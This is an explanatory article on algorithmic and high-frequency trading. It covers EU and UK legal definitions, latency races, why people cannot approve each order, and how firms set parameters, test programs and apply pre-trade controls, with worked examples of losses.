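# Algorithmic and High-Frequency Trading Without Human Approval of Each Trade: Oversight and Consent

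## What does a trading program decide, and what is left to people?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. A broker may use a program to buy a large block of shares for a pension fund in small pieces over an afternoon. A specialist firm may use one to trade with its own money, posting and withdrawing prices all day. High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that depends on very short delays and involves very many orders and cancellations. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) wrote in a briefing for national regulators that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays".

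People rarely approve a trading program's orders one at a time. They write the program, set its limits, watch it run and stop it if something goes wrong. This raises a question about control (how far people govern trades they never see) and one about consent (why the law should hold anyone to such a trade). Both answers depend on exactly what the program chooses, which is easiest to see in a single small purchase.

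### One trade, from order to match

An exchange keeps an order book for each share it lists. The book is a list of unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price and usually, where prices are equal, by time of arrival. Suppose that the book for one company looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Placed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 | various traders |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 (arrived later) | an investment fund |
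| Sell | $10.02 | 200 (arrived earlier) | a market maker |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 | the same market maker |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 | various traders |

The best bid is the highest price that any buyer offers, here $10.00. The best ask is the lowest price that any seller will take, here $10.02. The bid-ask spread is the difference, two cents.

An investor now wants 100 shares. She could send a limit order, which names the worst price she will accept. A limit order to buy at $10.01 would match nothing, because no seller will take less than $10.02. The exchange would add it to the book as the new best bid, and it might fill a second later or never. She instead sends a market order, which names no price and takes the best one available. The exchange's computer pairs it with the market maker's offer, which is ahead of the fund's because it arrived earlier. She pays $1,002 for the shares.

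A market maker is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. If it sells 100 shares at $10.02 and soon buys 100 at $10.00, it makes two dollars and holds the same number of shares as before. But if good news lifts the share to $10.20 before it updates its offer, a faster trader will buy at $10.02 and the market maker will lose about 18 cents a share. It therefore has to cancel and replace its quotes on every share it covers whenever the market shifts, and firms give that job to programs. In the example, the market maker's program posted the offer and the exchange's computer matched it, and nobody at the firm looked at the sale before it happened.

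### Carrying out an order, or choosing one

If the investor had wanted 50,000 shares, a single market order would have bought every share offered at $10.02, then at $10.03, and then at still higher prices. Large investors avoid this by having a program split the large order, known as the parent order, into small child orders. One common method, TWAP (time-weighted average price), spreads the purchase evenly over time, so buying 50,000 shares over five hours means buying about 167 a minute. Another, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), buys more when the market is busy. An iceberg order shows the market only a small part of its full size. In each case, a person chooses which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how many, and the program decides the rest.

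Other programs choose the trade itself. They send an order when prices or other data meet conditions that a person wrote or the program derived from past data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, also separates "investment decision" algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from "order execution" algorithms, which generate and submit the orders once that decision is made. A firm can combine the two, so that one program picks the trade and another executes it with no person in between.

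HFT programs are among those that choose their own trades, and they use several strategies. The Japanese edition of the Financial Services Agency's report, *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025), defines market making much as above. It describes arbitrage as profiting from price gaps, either between related securities or between two markets in the same security, and directional trading as profiting from forecasts of short-term price movements. The English edition, *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), attributes only about 15% of the value of high-speed trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange to market making, about the same share to arbitrage, and about 45% to directional strategies. The rest is unclassified.

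Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argued that EU rules wrongly treat HFT as one category with one set of benefits and risks, and proposed dropping it as a regulatory category. The Tokyo breakdown gives that argument some support, because market makers, who stand ready to trade with all comers, account for less than half of the money.

### What the law counts as algorithmic trading

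The EU defines algorithmic trading in MiFID II, the directive that governs European securities markets. Britain kept the wording after it left the EU, and it appears under *algorithmic trading* in the FCA Handbook, the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A computer algorithm must automatically determine individual parameters of orders, such as whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after submission. There must also be "limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process them without determining any parameter, confirm them, or handle the paperwork after a trade.

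ESMA's briefing treats an order as algorithmic if a computer picked its price or size, even if a trader approved it before it was sent. Some firms require this approval for every order and might say that they therefore do no algorithmic trading, but on ESMA's view a firm falls outside the definition only where people determine every parameter. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity stays outside, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. A router that selects only the venue also stays outside, but one that sets any other feature of the order is covered. This reading gives the definition's condition about human intervention very little effect. The briefing is not binding, but it is still the best guide to how European supervisors will apply the definition.

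Martins Pereira had objected that the EU definition omitted some simple execution algorithms, on the mistaken assumption that simple programs carry little risk. She wanted the law amended to include all of them. ESMA's briefing, six years later, counts the automated slicing of large orders as algorithmic trading, along with TWAP, VWAP and iceberg logic. If national regulators follow the briefing, much of this gap will close without an amendment. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS cautions that the rules' reach may still be limited, because the duties attached to the definition concern orders sent to trading venues, and many investment managers have no direct connection to a venue.

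The FCA Handbook's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry, which again follows MiFID II, defines high-frequency trading more narrowly, with three conditions. First, the firm must use infrastructure intended to minimise latency (the delay between an event, such as a price change, and the order sent in response). This must include at least one of Servers in the exchange's data centre (co-location), servers near it (proximity hosting), or a high-speed direct connection. Second, the system must determine the initiation, generation, routing or execution of orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". Third, it must send orders, quotes or cancellations, together called messages, at a high rate through the day. The UK text in Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique* sets one threshold for that rate at an average of at least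 two messages a second in any single instrument.

The legal definition of high-frequency trading depends in part on no person having to approve each order. A firm whose traders accept every order by hand may still be an algorithmic trader under ESMA's interpretation, but it cannot be a high-frequency trader.

### How much of the market is high-frequency

Japan has required high-speed traders to register since 2018, so it publishes unusually good figures on them. According to the Financial Services Agency, they accounted for between 32% and 37% of the value traded each month on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in the first half of 2025. They placed about 75% of new orders and made about 85% of cancellations, but accounted for only 30–40% of executed orders, so their orders were much less likely than other traders' to end in a trade.

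The imbalance is greater on the Osaka Exchange, where Japan's main futures and options trade. High-speed traders accounted for between a third and a half of the value traded there in the same months, but sent around 99% of new orders. About 85% of their orders were "fill and kill" orders, meaning the exchange immediately cancels any part it cannot match. If people had to approve orders in Osaka, they would in practice be approving the output of these firms' programs, most of which never becomes a trade.

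Europe has no comparable official series. Global Trading (2025), a trade magazine, compared Tokyo's 35% at the end of 2024 with 17% on Eurex, a large European derivatives exchange, but the Eurex figure comes from the magazine's own analysis and may not count the same things. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a note on the first EU-wide study, reported that HFT made up from 24% to 43% of the value traded in a sample of 100 European shares in May 2013, depending on how the regulator identified it. Those figures are old, but the width of the range is a reason to distrust any percentage quoted without a definition of HFT.

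### Three forms of oversight

People can oversee a trading program in three ways, and many firms combine them.

Under per-trade approval, the program proposes a price and a quantity, and a person must accept each order before it goes out, as in ESMA's example of the trader who authorises orders before submission. The law gives some weight to this human involvement. The European Commission's regulation exempts programs that only make investment decisions from its testing requirements, if their orders are then executed "by non-automated means and with human intervention".

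Under supervision, the program sends orders by itself while people watch its activity and can intervene. They rely on automatic alerts and, in an emergency, a kill switch, which cancels the firm's unfilled orders at once but does not undo completed trades. Supervisors therefore oversee the trading as a whole and learn of any particular trade only after the exchange has matched it.

Before a trading program starts, a person sets its parameters, which are the values and boundaries within which it chooses its own orders. They may specify which shares it can trade or how large a position it can build. Automatic checks can then block any order outside these limits. The person's decision covers every later order, including orders in circumstances that nobody considered when setting the limits.

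Where a program trades without per-trade approval, people approve the program itself. EU and UK rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of a program that leads to execution. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade on their own account. Many kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, listing each one's intended behaviour, its owner and the people approved to operate it. New programs often needed sign-off from several parts of the business, and some firms first sent small pilot trades into the live market and studied the results closely. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor. But some inventories did not name the people allowed to run the algorithm. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms also lacked a good technical understanding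 of how those had been developed, and approval is a weaker safeguard when the approver cannot explain what the program does.

How much such an approval covers depends partly on the kind of program. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can rerun yesterday's market data and reconstruct why the program sent each order. A non-deterministic program may produce different orders from identical data, for example because it randomly varies the size and timing of child orders to hide the parent order from other traders. Even a deterministic program can make a trade its author never imagined, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices and fixed rules can produce unexpected results when prices are strange. It can also be hard to understand. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, sorts programs that negotiate contracts by whether people can follow their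 inner logic ("clear box") or not ("black box"), and a large statistical model that has stopped learning can be both deterministic and a black box.

### Whose program, and whose money

The "user" of a trading program may be any of several people, and what each has agreed to is different.

The simplest case is a firm that trades its own money, like the ten in the FCA's review. The same firm approves the program, sets its limits, and takes the profit or loss. If it objects to a trade, its dispute is with its own engineers or the other party to the trade.

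A broker's execution program spends a client's money. The client has agreed to the parent order, say to buy 50,000 shares by the end of the day at no more than $10.50. The broker chose the program and may also have chosen its settings. Neither has agreed to the particular purchase of 167 shares at 2:14 p.m., except through that earlier instruction.

Some clients run their own programs and use the broker mainly to send orders to the exchange, an arrangement that EU law calls direct electronic access. The client decides what to trade and how, but its orders carry the broker's trading code, and the European Commission's regulation keeps the broker responsible for them. Another company that is not a party to any of the trades may have written the program.

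In the most hands-off case, a client hands over an account and lets someone else's program decide everything. The client may never have heard of the shares the program buys, and may have agreed to nothing more specific than a strategy and a level of risk.

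## Why can a trader not approve each order?

If a firm required a person to approve every order before its program sent it, it would face three obstacles. Prices can change before the person has finished reading the prompt. There may be more orders than any staff could read. And the person may learn little from a single order about whether the program is working properly. These obstacles affect some kinds of trading much more than others, and removing one would not remove the rest.

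### How quickly people and programs react

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. This is about the simplest response a person can make, since the participants knew what was coming and had nothing to decide. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 after subtracting the delays in the equipment. The researchers estimated that noticing the image alone took about 131 milliseconds.

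A trader also has to read an order before approving it. The adults tested in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute. At that speed, a ten-word prompt takes about 2.4 seconds to read. A practised trader would recognise a familiar prompt faster, but probably not faster than people react to a bull's-eye.

Trading programs can respond far faster than a person can. At Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives exchange, at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) pass between a price update leaving the exchange's system and a trader's response reaching it, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). The exchange's own equipment accounts for all of that minimum. In the most active products, about ten trading firms had total times below 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems added less than 43 nanoseconds.

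Some firms start even earlier, using programs that begin sending an order before they have read the whole price update. If the rest of the update gives no reason to trade, the program redirects the half-sent order to an address where the exchange's network discards it. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* covers a related dispute, in which a firm called Mosaic alleges that some traders used malformed data packets to gain a few more nanoseconds.

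In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp timed responses to trades in Euro Stoxx 50 futures at Eurex from January to August 2025, after deducting the exchange's fixed minimum. The fastest group, which they associate with specialised chips, took 0.08 to 0.33 microseconds (millionths of a second). A second group, running optimised software, took 3.7 to 6 microseconds. For everyone else, the middle half of the times lay between 107 and 218 milliseconds. This last range is less reliable because the method treats every order as a response to the most recent trade, so for slower traders it may only measure the time since that trade.

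A person who presses a button after 213 milliseconds, without reading anything, is therefore more than 40,000 times slower than a typical program in the second group.

### How a rival takes an outdated quote

Suppose the market maker from the earlier example, which is offering 200 shares at $10.02, requires a person to approve every new quote. Good news then lifts the share price to $10.20 on another exchange. The market maker's program proposes a higher offer and shows its trader the prompt "Move offer of 200 shares from $10.02 to $10.21? Accept?" The times below are illustrative, but they are consistent with the measurements above and with the processing times of a real exchange.

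| Time since the new price reached both firms | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | A rival's program sends an order to buy 200 shares at $10.02. The market maker's program displays its prompt. |
| 200 microseconds | The exchange has matched the rival's order. The market maker has sold its shares. |
| 131 milliseconds | The trader notices the prompt. |
| 213 milliseconds | The trader could press "accept", but only without reading. |
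| 2.4 seconds | The trader finishes reading. |
| 2.5 seconds | The trader accepts. The exchange rejects the change, because the offer no longer exists. |

The market maker has lost 18 cents a share, or $36 in total. The rival's program only had to compare two public prices and send an order, without forecasting anything. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping" an outdated quote.

The firm could let the program withdraw quotes by itself and have a person approve only new ones. That would prevent this loss if the program were as fast as the rival's. But the market maker would then have no offer in the market until somebody approved a replacement, and by then the price might have moved again. In a busy market it would be absent for much of the day, and the quotes it did post would be seconds old. It could protect itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, but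 then investors would pay for the delay.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Published market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they cannot show how often traders race for outdated quotes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, instead analysed the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain these records. They cover FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

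The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book. Each had to be trying to take or cancel the quote, with at least one trying to take it. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail.

They also had to act at "the same time", which the researchers defined as the second message arriving too soon to be a response to the first. The researchers set this window by adding the time the exchange took to process the first message (about 150 microseconds in a typical case) to the shortest time in which any trader could react to the result (29 microseconds), up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

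The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The median gap between the first success and the first failure was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for the average share but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 90% of races, somebody took the quote before its owner could cancel it, so even market makers with fully automatic programs usually lost.

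Each race was worth about £2 on average. Together, the races were worth 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the total value traded. The researchers calculated that removing latency arbitrage would cut what investors pay for immediate trading by 17%, and estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. The global figure is the least reliable of these because the researchers extrapolated it from nine weeks on one exchange, and it ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race could last. The counts of races are much more reliable because they come directly from the exchange's records.

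Those records are now more than ten years old, and later evidence suggests that the margins have become smaller. In the Eurex data, Taibi and colleagues found the fastest group bunched between 0.11 and 0.12 microseconds, and they think a difference of 0.01 microseconds can decide who is first in the queue. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts opportunities for latency arbitrage more simply, using only ordinary quote data. It counts each time the midpoint between the best bid and ask jumps more than a cent above the previous ask or falls more than a cent below the previous bid. The jump to $10.20 would count. This method is easier to repeat across many shares, but it cannot show whether anyone raced.

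The London figures suggest that needing approval for each order would cost a market maker at most roughly £1,100 a day on one FTSE 100 share. This assumes that its quote is the target of every race in that share and that it never cancels in time. The actual loss would be lower, since other firms' quotes would be the target in many of the races.

Some slower firms stay in the market. Participants outside the six leading firms supplied about 58% of the quotes that others took in races. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow firm can lose every race and still break even at the same spread as fast firms, because a fast firm that posts a quote gives up the chance to snipe it. But a firm that loses a race by a few microseconds can still correct its price almost at once, while a firm that waits for a person's approval would leave the wrong price in the market for seconds and lose money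 on smaller price moves as well.

Direct estimates of the cost of delay are scarce. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) cites a study of one strategy on the German stock exchange, in which a 1% increase in latency was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood of an unwanted change in the order book. That relationship describes small differences between fast systems, so it can't be extrapolated to a delay thousands of times longer.

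### How many reviewers a firm would need

Suppose speed did not matter, and a firm's programs sent one million orders in a trading day of six and a half hours, or about 43 a second. If a person needed two seconds to review each order, the firm would need about 85 people reviewing orders all day without a break, each deciding on nearly 12,000.

The wage bill would be high but perhaps affordable. At $60 an hour, 85 reviewers would cost about $33,000 a day, or 3.3 cents an order. If one order in ten led to a trade, reviewing would add 33 cents to the cost of each trade. The market maker in the example earned two dollars by selling 100 shares and buying them back. Reviewing those two trades would cost 66 cents, about a third of that.

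Orders do not arrive evenly, so 85 people would not be enough. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of data on a heavily traded futures contract at CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, and found that market updates came in dense clusters, often with only about 7.5 microseconds between data packets. A trading program can keep up with that pace (Maciejewski's own system typically updated its copy of the order book in about one microsecond), but human reviewers could not. If a tenth of the firm's million orders fell in a single minute, the firm would need more than 3,300 reviewers for that minute, and most of them would have nothing to do for the rest of the day.

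Real exchanges handle far more than this. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025) reports that the exchange's trading system received 1.25 billion requests from all firms on 7 April 2025, and a peak of 201,000 a second that June. If each review took two seconds, keeping up with the peak rate would need about 400,000 reviewers. A single connection can carry up to 250 transactions a second, which would need 500 reviewers, and a firm can order up to 600 connections at Eurex.

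A firm could ask people to review only a sample of orders, or only the unusual ones. They would have fewer orders to review, but most orders would go out without anyone's approval, and the firm would be supervising its program rather than approving each order.

### What a reviewer could judge from one order

Suppose the firm has all the time and staff it needs, and a reviewer sees a proposal to buy 100 shares at $10.00. She can check that the firm is allowed to trade the share, that the price is close to the market and that the quantity is ordinary. These checks would catch a misplaced decimal point or a broken data feed. But they only compare one number with another, which a computer does faster and without getting tired. People can also let through an order that is plainly wrong, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

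A trader would find it much harder to tell whether the order makes sense. A market maker may be buying because it sold too many shares a moment ago. An arbitrage program may pay what looks like a high price because it is selling something almost identical for more. To judge either order, she would need to see the firm's other trades and know what the program was trying to do. The danger may also come from the combined size of many orders. A faulty program could propose 1,000 separate purchases of 100 shares, each at a fair price, and leave the firm with 100,000 shares that it cannot afford. A reviewer who saw only one purchase at a time could reasonably accept them all.

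A loss on one trade also would not show that the program had made a mistake. In the London data, the winner had lost money one second later in about 20% of races, even though sniping is about as close to a sure profit as trading gets. Large high-frequency firms like Virtu make their money on the average across many trades. Aquilina and colleagues cite Virtu's chief executive, who indicated that around 51–52% of the firm's trades were profitable.

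A reviewer would need a great many trades to see such a small advantage. If each trade is an independent win or loss, the typical random error in the share of wins after *n* trades is about 0.5/√*n*. To distinguish a program that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50%, that error should be no more than about half a percentage point:

0.5/√*n* = 0.005, so *n* = 10,000

At two seconds a trade, the trader would spend more than five and a half hours collecting the evidence. She would learn something about the program but almost nothing about any single order.

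Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, describes two further difficulties, both from the legal scholar Andrew Tutt. People may be unable to predict what an algorithm will do, or to explain afterwards why it did it. Allen is most concerned about programs that learn their own rules from data, and she says that her article argues for caution and does not weigh costs against benefits.

The Eurex study suggests that her concern applies less to the very fastest trading. The specialised chips in the top group can run only simple rules, such as a threshold for price or size, so a reviewer with enough time could understand any one of their orders. The slightly slower software programs can use predictive models, which make their orders harder to understand. A market that moved slowly enough for approval might therefore attract more complicated orders that are harder to judge. Allen proposes that regulators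 approve some algorithms before firms use them, which would at least let the reviewer test how a program behaves over many trades.

### Would slower exchanges leave time for approval?

A market maker that waits for a person to approve each order loses money because its competitors do not wait. An exchange could change this by slowing everyone down, which economists have proposed for other reasons.

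Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed latency arbitrage on exchanges processing orders continuously and one at a time. Even if every trader learns news at the same instant, the exchange must process one order first. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price.

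Suppose the share in the example jumps to $10.20 halfway through an interval. The market maker's program has 50 milliseconds to replace its offer, which is plenty of time. If it fails, several rivals will bid for the same 200 shares. None of them gains by being first, so they have to compete on price. Their bids push the price up towards $10.20, and the market maker loses little or nothing.

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US stock exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds, during which its computer can update certain orders whose prices follow the market. Other designs delay only the orders that would take an existing quote, giving its owner a moment to withdraw it. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected Cboe's proposal for this kind of delay on its EDGA stock exchange. The London Metal Exchange also proposed one for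 gold and silver futures.

| Event | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| IEX speed bump | 0.35 |
| Cboe EDGA proposal | 4 |
| London Metal Exchange proposal | 8 |
| Batch auction every tenth of a second | up to 100 |
| Person notices an image | 131 |
| Person presses a button | 213 |
| Person reads a ten-word prompt | 2,400 |

None of these designs leaves a trader time to approve each order. Even the batch auction would usually end before a trader noticed an order to approve. The designs are meant to stop programs from gaining an advantage by being a few microseconds faster than others, and they can do that without involving people.

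An exchange could hold auctions much less often. If it held one every ten seconds, a price change would come on average five seconds before the next auction, which is enough time for a trader to read a short prompt. But a market maker with one bid and one offer in each of 500 shares would have 1,000 quotes to approve for every auction. At two seconds each, it would need 200 reviewers. With an auction every minute, it would need about 33. Longer intervals therefore ease the problems of both speed and number, though the reviewers would still look at one quote at a time.

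Slowing an exchange so that traders could approve each order would make everyone else wait too. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) makes this criticism of one family of remedies, which reduce the rewards for speed but impose "artificial waiting on all participants". A minute is a long time for an investor who wants to sell during bad news. Prices would also keep moving on any exchange that had not slowed down, so an exchange could not easily make the change alone.

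Aquilina and colleagues note that people stood between buyers and sellers in most financial transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, so trades once moved at a human pace. Trading became clearly cheaper when computers took over, but most of the savings seem to have come early, before firms were competing over microseconds. An exchange could probably slow down to a tenth of a second without losing much of that saving, but slowing down to the speed of a human reader would put more of it at risk. It is fair to call per-trade approval impractical for market making on today's exchanges, but people designed these markets and could design them differently.

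### Where a person can still approve the trade

Many trading decisions can wait half a minute for a person to check them. A pension fund that wants 50,000 shares by the end of the afternoon has time to check the parent order. So does a fund that adjusts its holdings once a month, or a client whose language-model trading agent suggests a few trades a week.

The cost of such a delay is usually small. Over short periods, the typical size of a price change grows roughly with the square root of time. If a share typically moves 2% in a trading day of 23,400 seconds, then in 30 seconds it typically moves

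2% × √(30/23,400) ≈ 0.07%

On a purchase of 50,000 shares at $10.02, that comes to about $360. The fund is about as likely to gain it as to lose it, so the effect should largely cancel out over many orders.

A market maker's errors from delay add up, because a rival takes its old price when it is too generous and nobody takes it when it is unattractive. A delay that hardly matters to a pension fund can therefore ruin a market maker. An investor acting on news that others were about to learn would face a similar problem. The shortest strategies could not wait at all. Harrison (2022), in *Essays in High Frequency Trading and Market Structure*, mentions some that could be complete in about 300 milliseconds, before anyone had read the approval prompt.

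A person could even approve the child orders in some cases. If the TWAP program from the earlier example sends one order of about 167 shares a minute, it will send only 300 in five hours. A trader could spend ten seconds on each and still look after several parent orders at once. This is presumably how some of the firms in ESMA's briefing authorise every order. Approving each order works less well if the program posts child orders as limit orders and keeps adjusting them, because each one can become outdated like a market maker's quote.

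It is also unclear what the trader's approval of each order would add. She has already decided to buy the shares, and the 140th purchase of 167 differs from the 139th only in its price. She may do more good by watching the average price and stopping the program if that price drifts too far.

Even for a single large order, the approval has to allow for price changes. If a trader approves a purchase at exactly $10.02 and the price rises by a cent while she is reading, the program needs her approval again. Traders avoid this by approving a limit, such as "no more than $10.05, before 3 p.m." The program then chooses the exact price and time.

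## What does a person control by setting parameters?

A trading firm can set other parameters in advance besides a price limit and a deadline. People at the firm decide what the program should try to achieve, which securities it may trade, how it should set its prices and how much it may risk. Automatic checks called pre-trade controls enforce the limits before an order reaches the exchange.

### Decisions before the first order

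The market maker from the earlier examples might start its program with these settings, which are invented:

| Decision | Setting | What the program still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Earn the spread, without betting on where the price will go | When to quote and when to stay out |
| Instruments | One company's shares, on two exchanges | Which exchange to quote on |
| Quoting rule | Bid and ask at least two cents apart, for 200 shares each; lower both by one cent for every 1,000 shares held | The exact prices, all day |
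| Position limit | Never hold or owe more than 5,000 shares | How many to hold at any moment |
| Loss limit | Stop after losing $2,000 in a day | Which trades to risk the money on |

A person who sets the quoting rule decides in advance how the program will adjust its prices, without knowing when it will need to. Suppose the program would normally bid $10.00 and offer at $10.02, but it has bought 2,000 more shares than it has sold. It lowers its bid to $9.98 and its offer to $10.00. The lower offer attracts buyers, the lower bid discourages sellers, and the holding shrinks. Somebody also has to choose what the program does when its price data fail. It might withdraw its quotes or use a preset price. A preset price led to the Singapore case Quoine v B2C2.

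A position limit is firmer than a loss limit because the firm can check before each order whether the order could take the holding above the limit, but it can only measure a loss after the price has moved. Suppose a program has a position limit of 5,000 shares and a loss limit of $2,000. If it holds 5,000 shares and bad news cuts the price by a dollar in one jump, the firm loses $5,000, and the loss limit only stops the program from trading further.

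RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires firms to make some of these decisions but lets them choose the numbers. Before deploying a program, a firm must limit the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions its strategy can build up, and the number of trading venues it uses. A separate provision requires limits on market and credit risk based on the firm's capital, strategy and experience, among other things.

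### Testing and staged release

RTS 6 also requires firms to test a program before using it. The tests must show that the program does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms must run the tests on systems separate from the ones they trade with, so that a test order can't become a real one.

Conformance testing is narrower. The firm connects the program to the exchange's system, or to the system of the broker providing access, and checks that it reads incoming data properly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching as intended. A program with a bad strategy could still pass. Once a year, the firm must also run its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests only capacity, so a program that passes may still make bad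 trades.

Replaying old market data comes closer to testing the strategy, but the other traders in the recording cannot react to the program's orders. Firms therefore have to learn something from live trading. In the preamble to the regulation, the European Commission tells them to begin with "cautious limits" and to watch the program more closely than usual, even if it has already worked well on another exchange.

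People at the firm will then keep changing the program. They must record each material change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that raises an order-size limit by 5% every month, for example, will have raised it by about 80% after a year. The briefing suggests that firms consider a new test whenever they alter their risk thresholds, move the program to a new market, replace a data feed or retrain a machine-learning component.

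### The checks on each order

Once the program is running, Article 15 of RTS 6 requires automatic checks on its orders. The faults in this table are examples for a share that trades at $50.

| Control | What it limits | A fault it could stop | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price may be from a reference price | A bid of $500 | Thousands of bids at $50.90 |
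| Maximum order value | The money in one order | An order for $25 million that should have been $25,000 | The $25,000 order, sent 1,000 times |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares in one order | An order for 500,000 shares that should have been 500 | The 500-share order, sent 1,000 times |
| Message limit | The number of new orders, changes and cancellations | A program stuck in a loop of posting and cancelling | A slow stream of bad orders |
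| Repeated-execution throttle | How many times a strategy may run before it is disabled | A strategy that keeps buying after it has bought enough | A single bad trade |

Value and volume need separate limits because share prices differ so much. An order for 10,000 shares is worth $1,000 at ten cents a share and $5 million at $500 a share. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a standard format for trading messages, has separate codes for price, value and quantity checks.

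Unlike the others, the throttle disables the trading system. After a set number of repetitions, it shuts the system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, whereas a price collar rejects one order and lets the program send the next.

Firms must count every order against these limits as soon as they send it. If they counted only completed trades, a program could leave hundreds of unfilled orders on the book without reaching the limits, and a sudden price move could fill them all at once.

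ESMA expects firms to check market makers' quotes as well, since another trader can accept a quote as soon as it reaches the exchange. It also expects them to check large orders before and after a program splits them. The pension fund's purchase of 50,000 shares, for example, is split into child orders of about 167. If somebody types 500,000 by mistake, each child order will be for about 1,670 shares, which may look ordinary, but a limit on the parent order would catch the error. If a fault makes the program run through its schedule twice, the parent order and every child order will look right, but the fund will buy 100,000 shares. To catch this, the firm has to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order.

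### What a faulty program can lose within its limits

Consider a program that sends 100 orders a second, each to buy 500 shares at about $50. An order is worth $25,000, which a trading firm could easily allow. Together the orders come to

500 × 100 × $50 = $2.5 million a second

If the program also has a price collar of 2% around a reference price of $50, it can pay up to $51. If a fault makes it always pay the maximum, it overpays by $1 a share on 50,000 shares a second, or $50,000 a second. In five seconds it would overpay by $250,000 without any order breaking a limit.

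This calculation assumes that the reference price stays at $50. Many firms would prefer a reference that follows the market, because a fixed one soon blocks sensible orders. In the earlier example, good news lifted the share from about $10.01 to $10.20, so the market maker needed to raise its bid to about $10.19. A 1% collar around the old price would have blocked that bid.

But the program's own purchases can move the market. Suppose the reference is the last traded price, reset once a second, and the faulty program always buys at the highest price allowed. In the worst case, each reset raises the ceiling by another 2%:

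| Second | Ceiling, fixed reference | Overpayment | Ceiling, moving reference | Overpayment compared with $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51.00 | $50,000 | $51.00 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $51.00 | $50,000 | $52.02 | $101,000 |
| 3 | $51.00 | $50,000 | $53.06 | $153,000 |
| 4 | $51.00 | $50,000 | $54.12 | $206,000 |
| 5 | $51.00 | $50,000 | $55.20 | $260,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 | | $770,000 |

After *n* seconds the ceiling is $50 × 1.02ⁿ, which reaches about $164 after a minute. In a real market, sellers would probably rush in long before then and slow the rise, but the collar itself would not stop it.

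RTS 6 partly deals with this by requiring collars that work over a period of time as well as on each order. The firm could add a rule that no order may be more than 5% above the price five minutes earlier. The ceiling would then stop at $52.50, and the overpayment in the first five seconds would fall from $770,000 to $526,000. The program would still overpay by $125,000 each second after that, until the price five minutes earlier was also a raised price and the ceiling could start to rise again.

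A cumulative cap limits the total. If the program may buy no more than 100,000 shares, it reaches the cap after two seconds. With a fixed reference, the most it can overpay is

100,000 × $50 × 2% = $100,000

With the moving reference, the figure is $151,000. In both cases the loss stops growing without anyone having to notice the fault.

The firm has to be careful about what it caps, because many position limits count only the net holding, meaning purchases minus sales. A faulty program could repeatedly buy 500 shares at $51 and sell them at $49, losing $1,000 each time, with both prices inside the collar. At 50 round trips a second, it would lose $50,000 a second while never holding more than 500 shares. A cap on total trading would stop it, and so would a throttle set at 200 executions.

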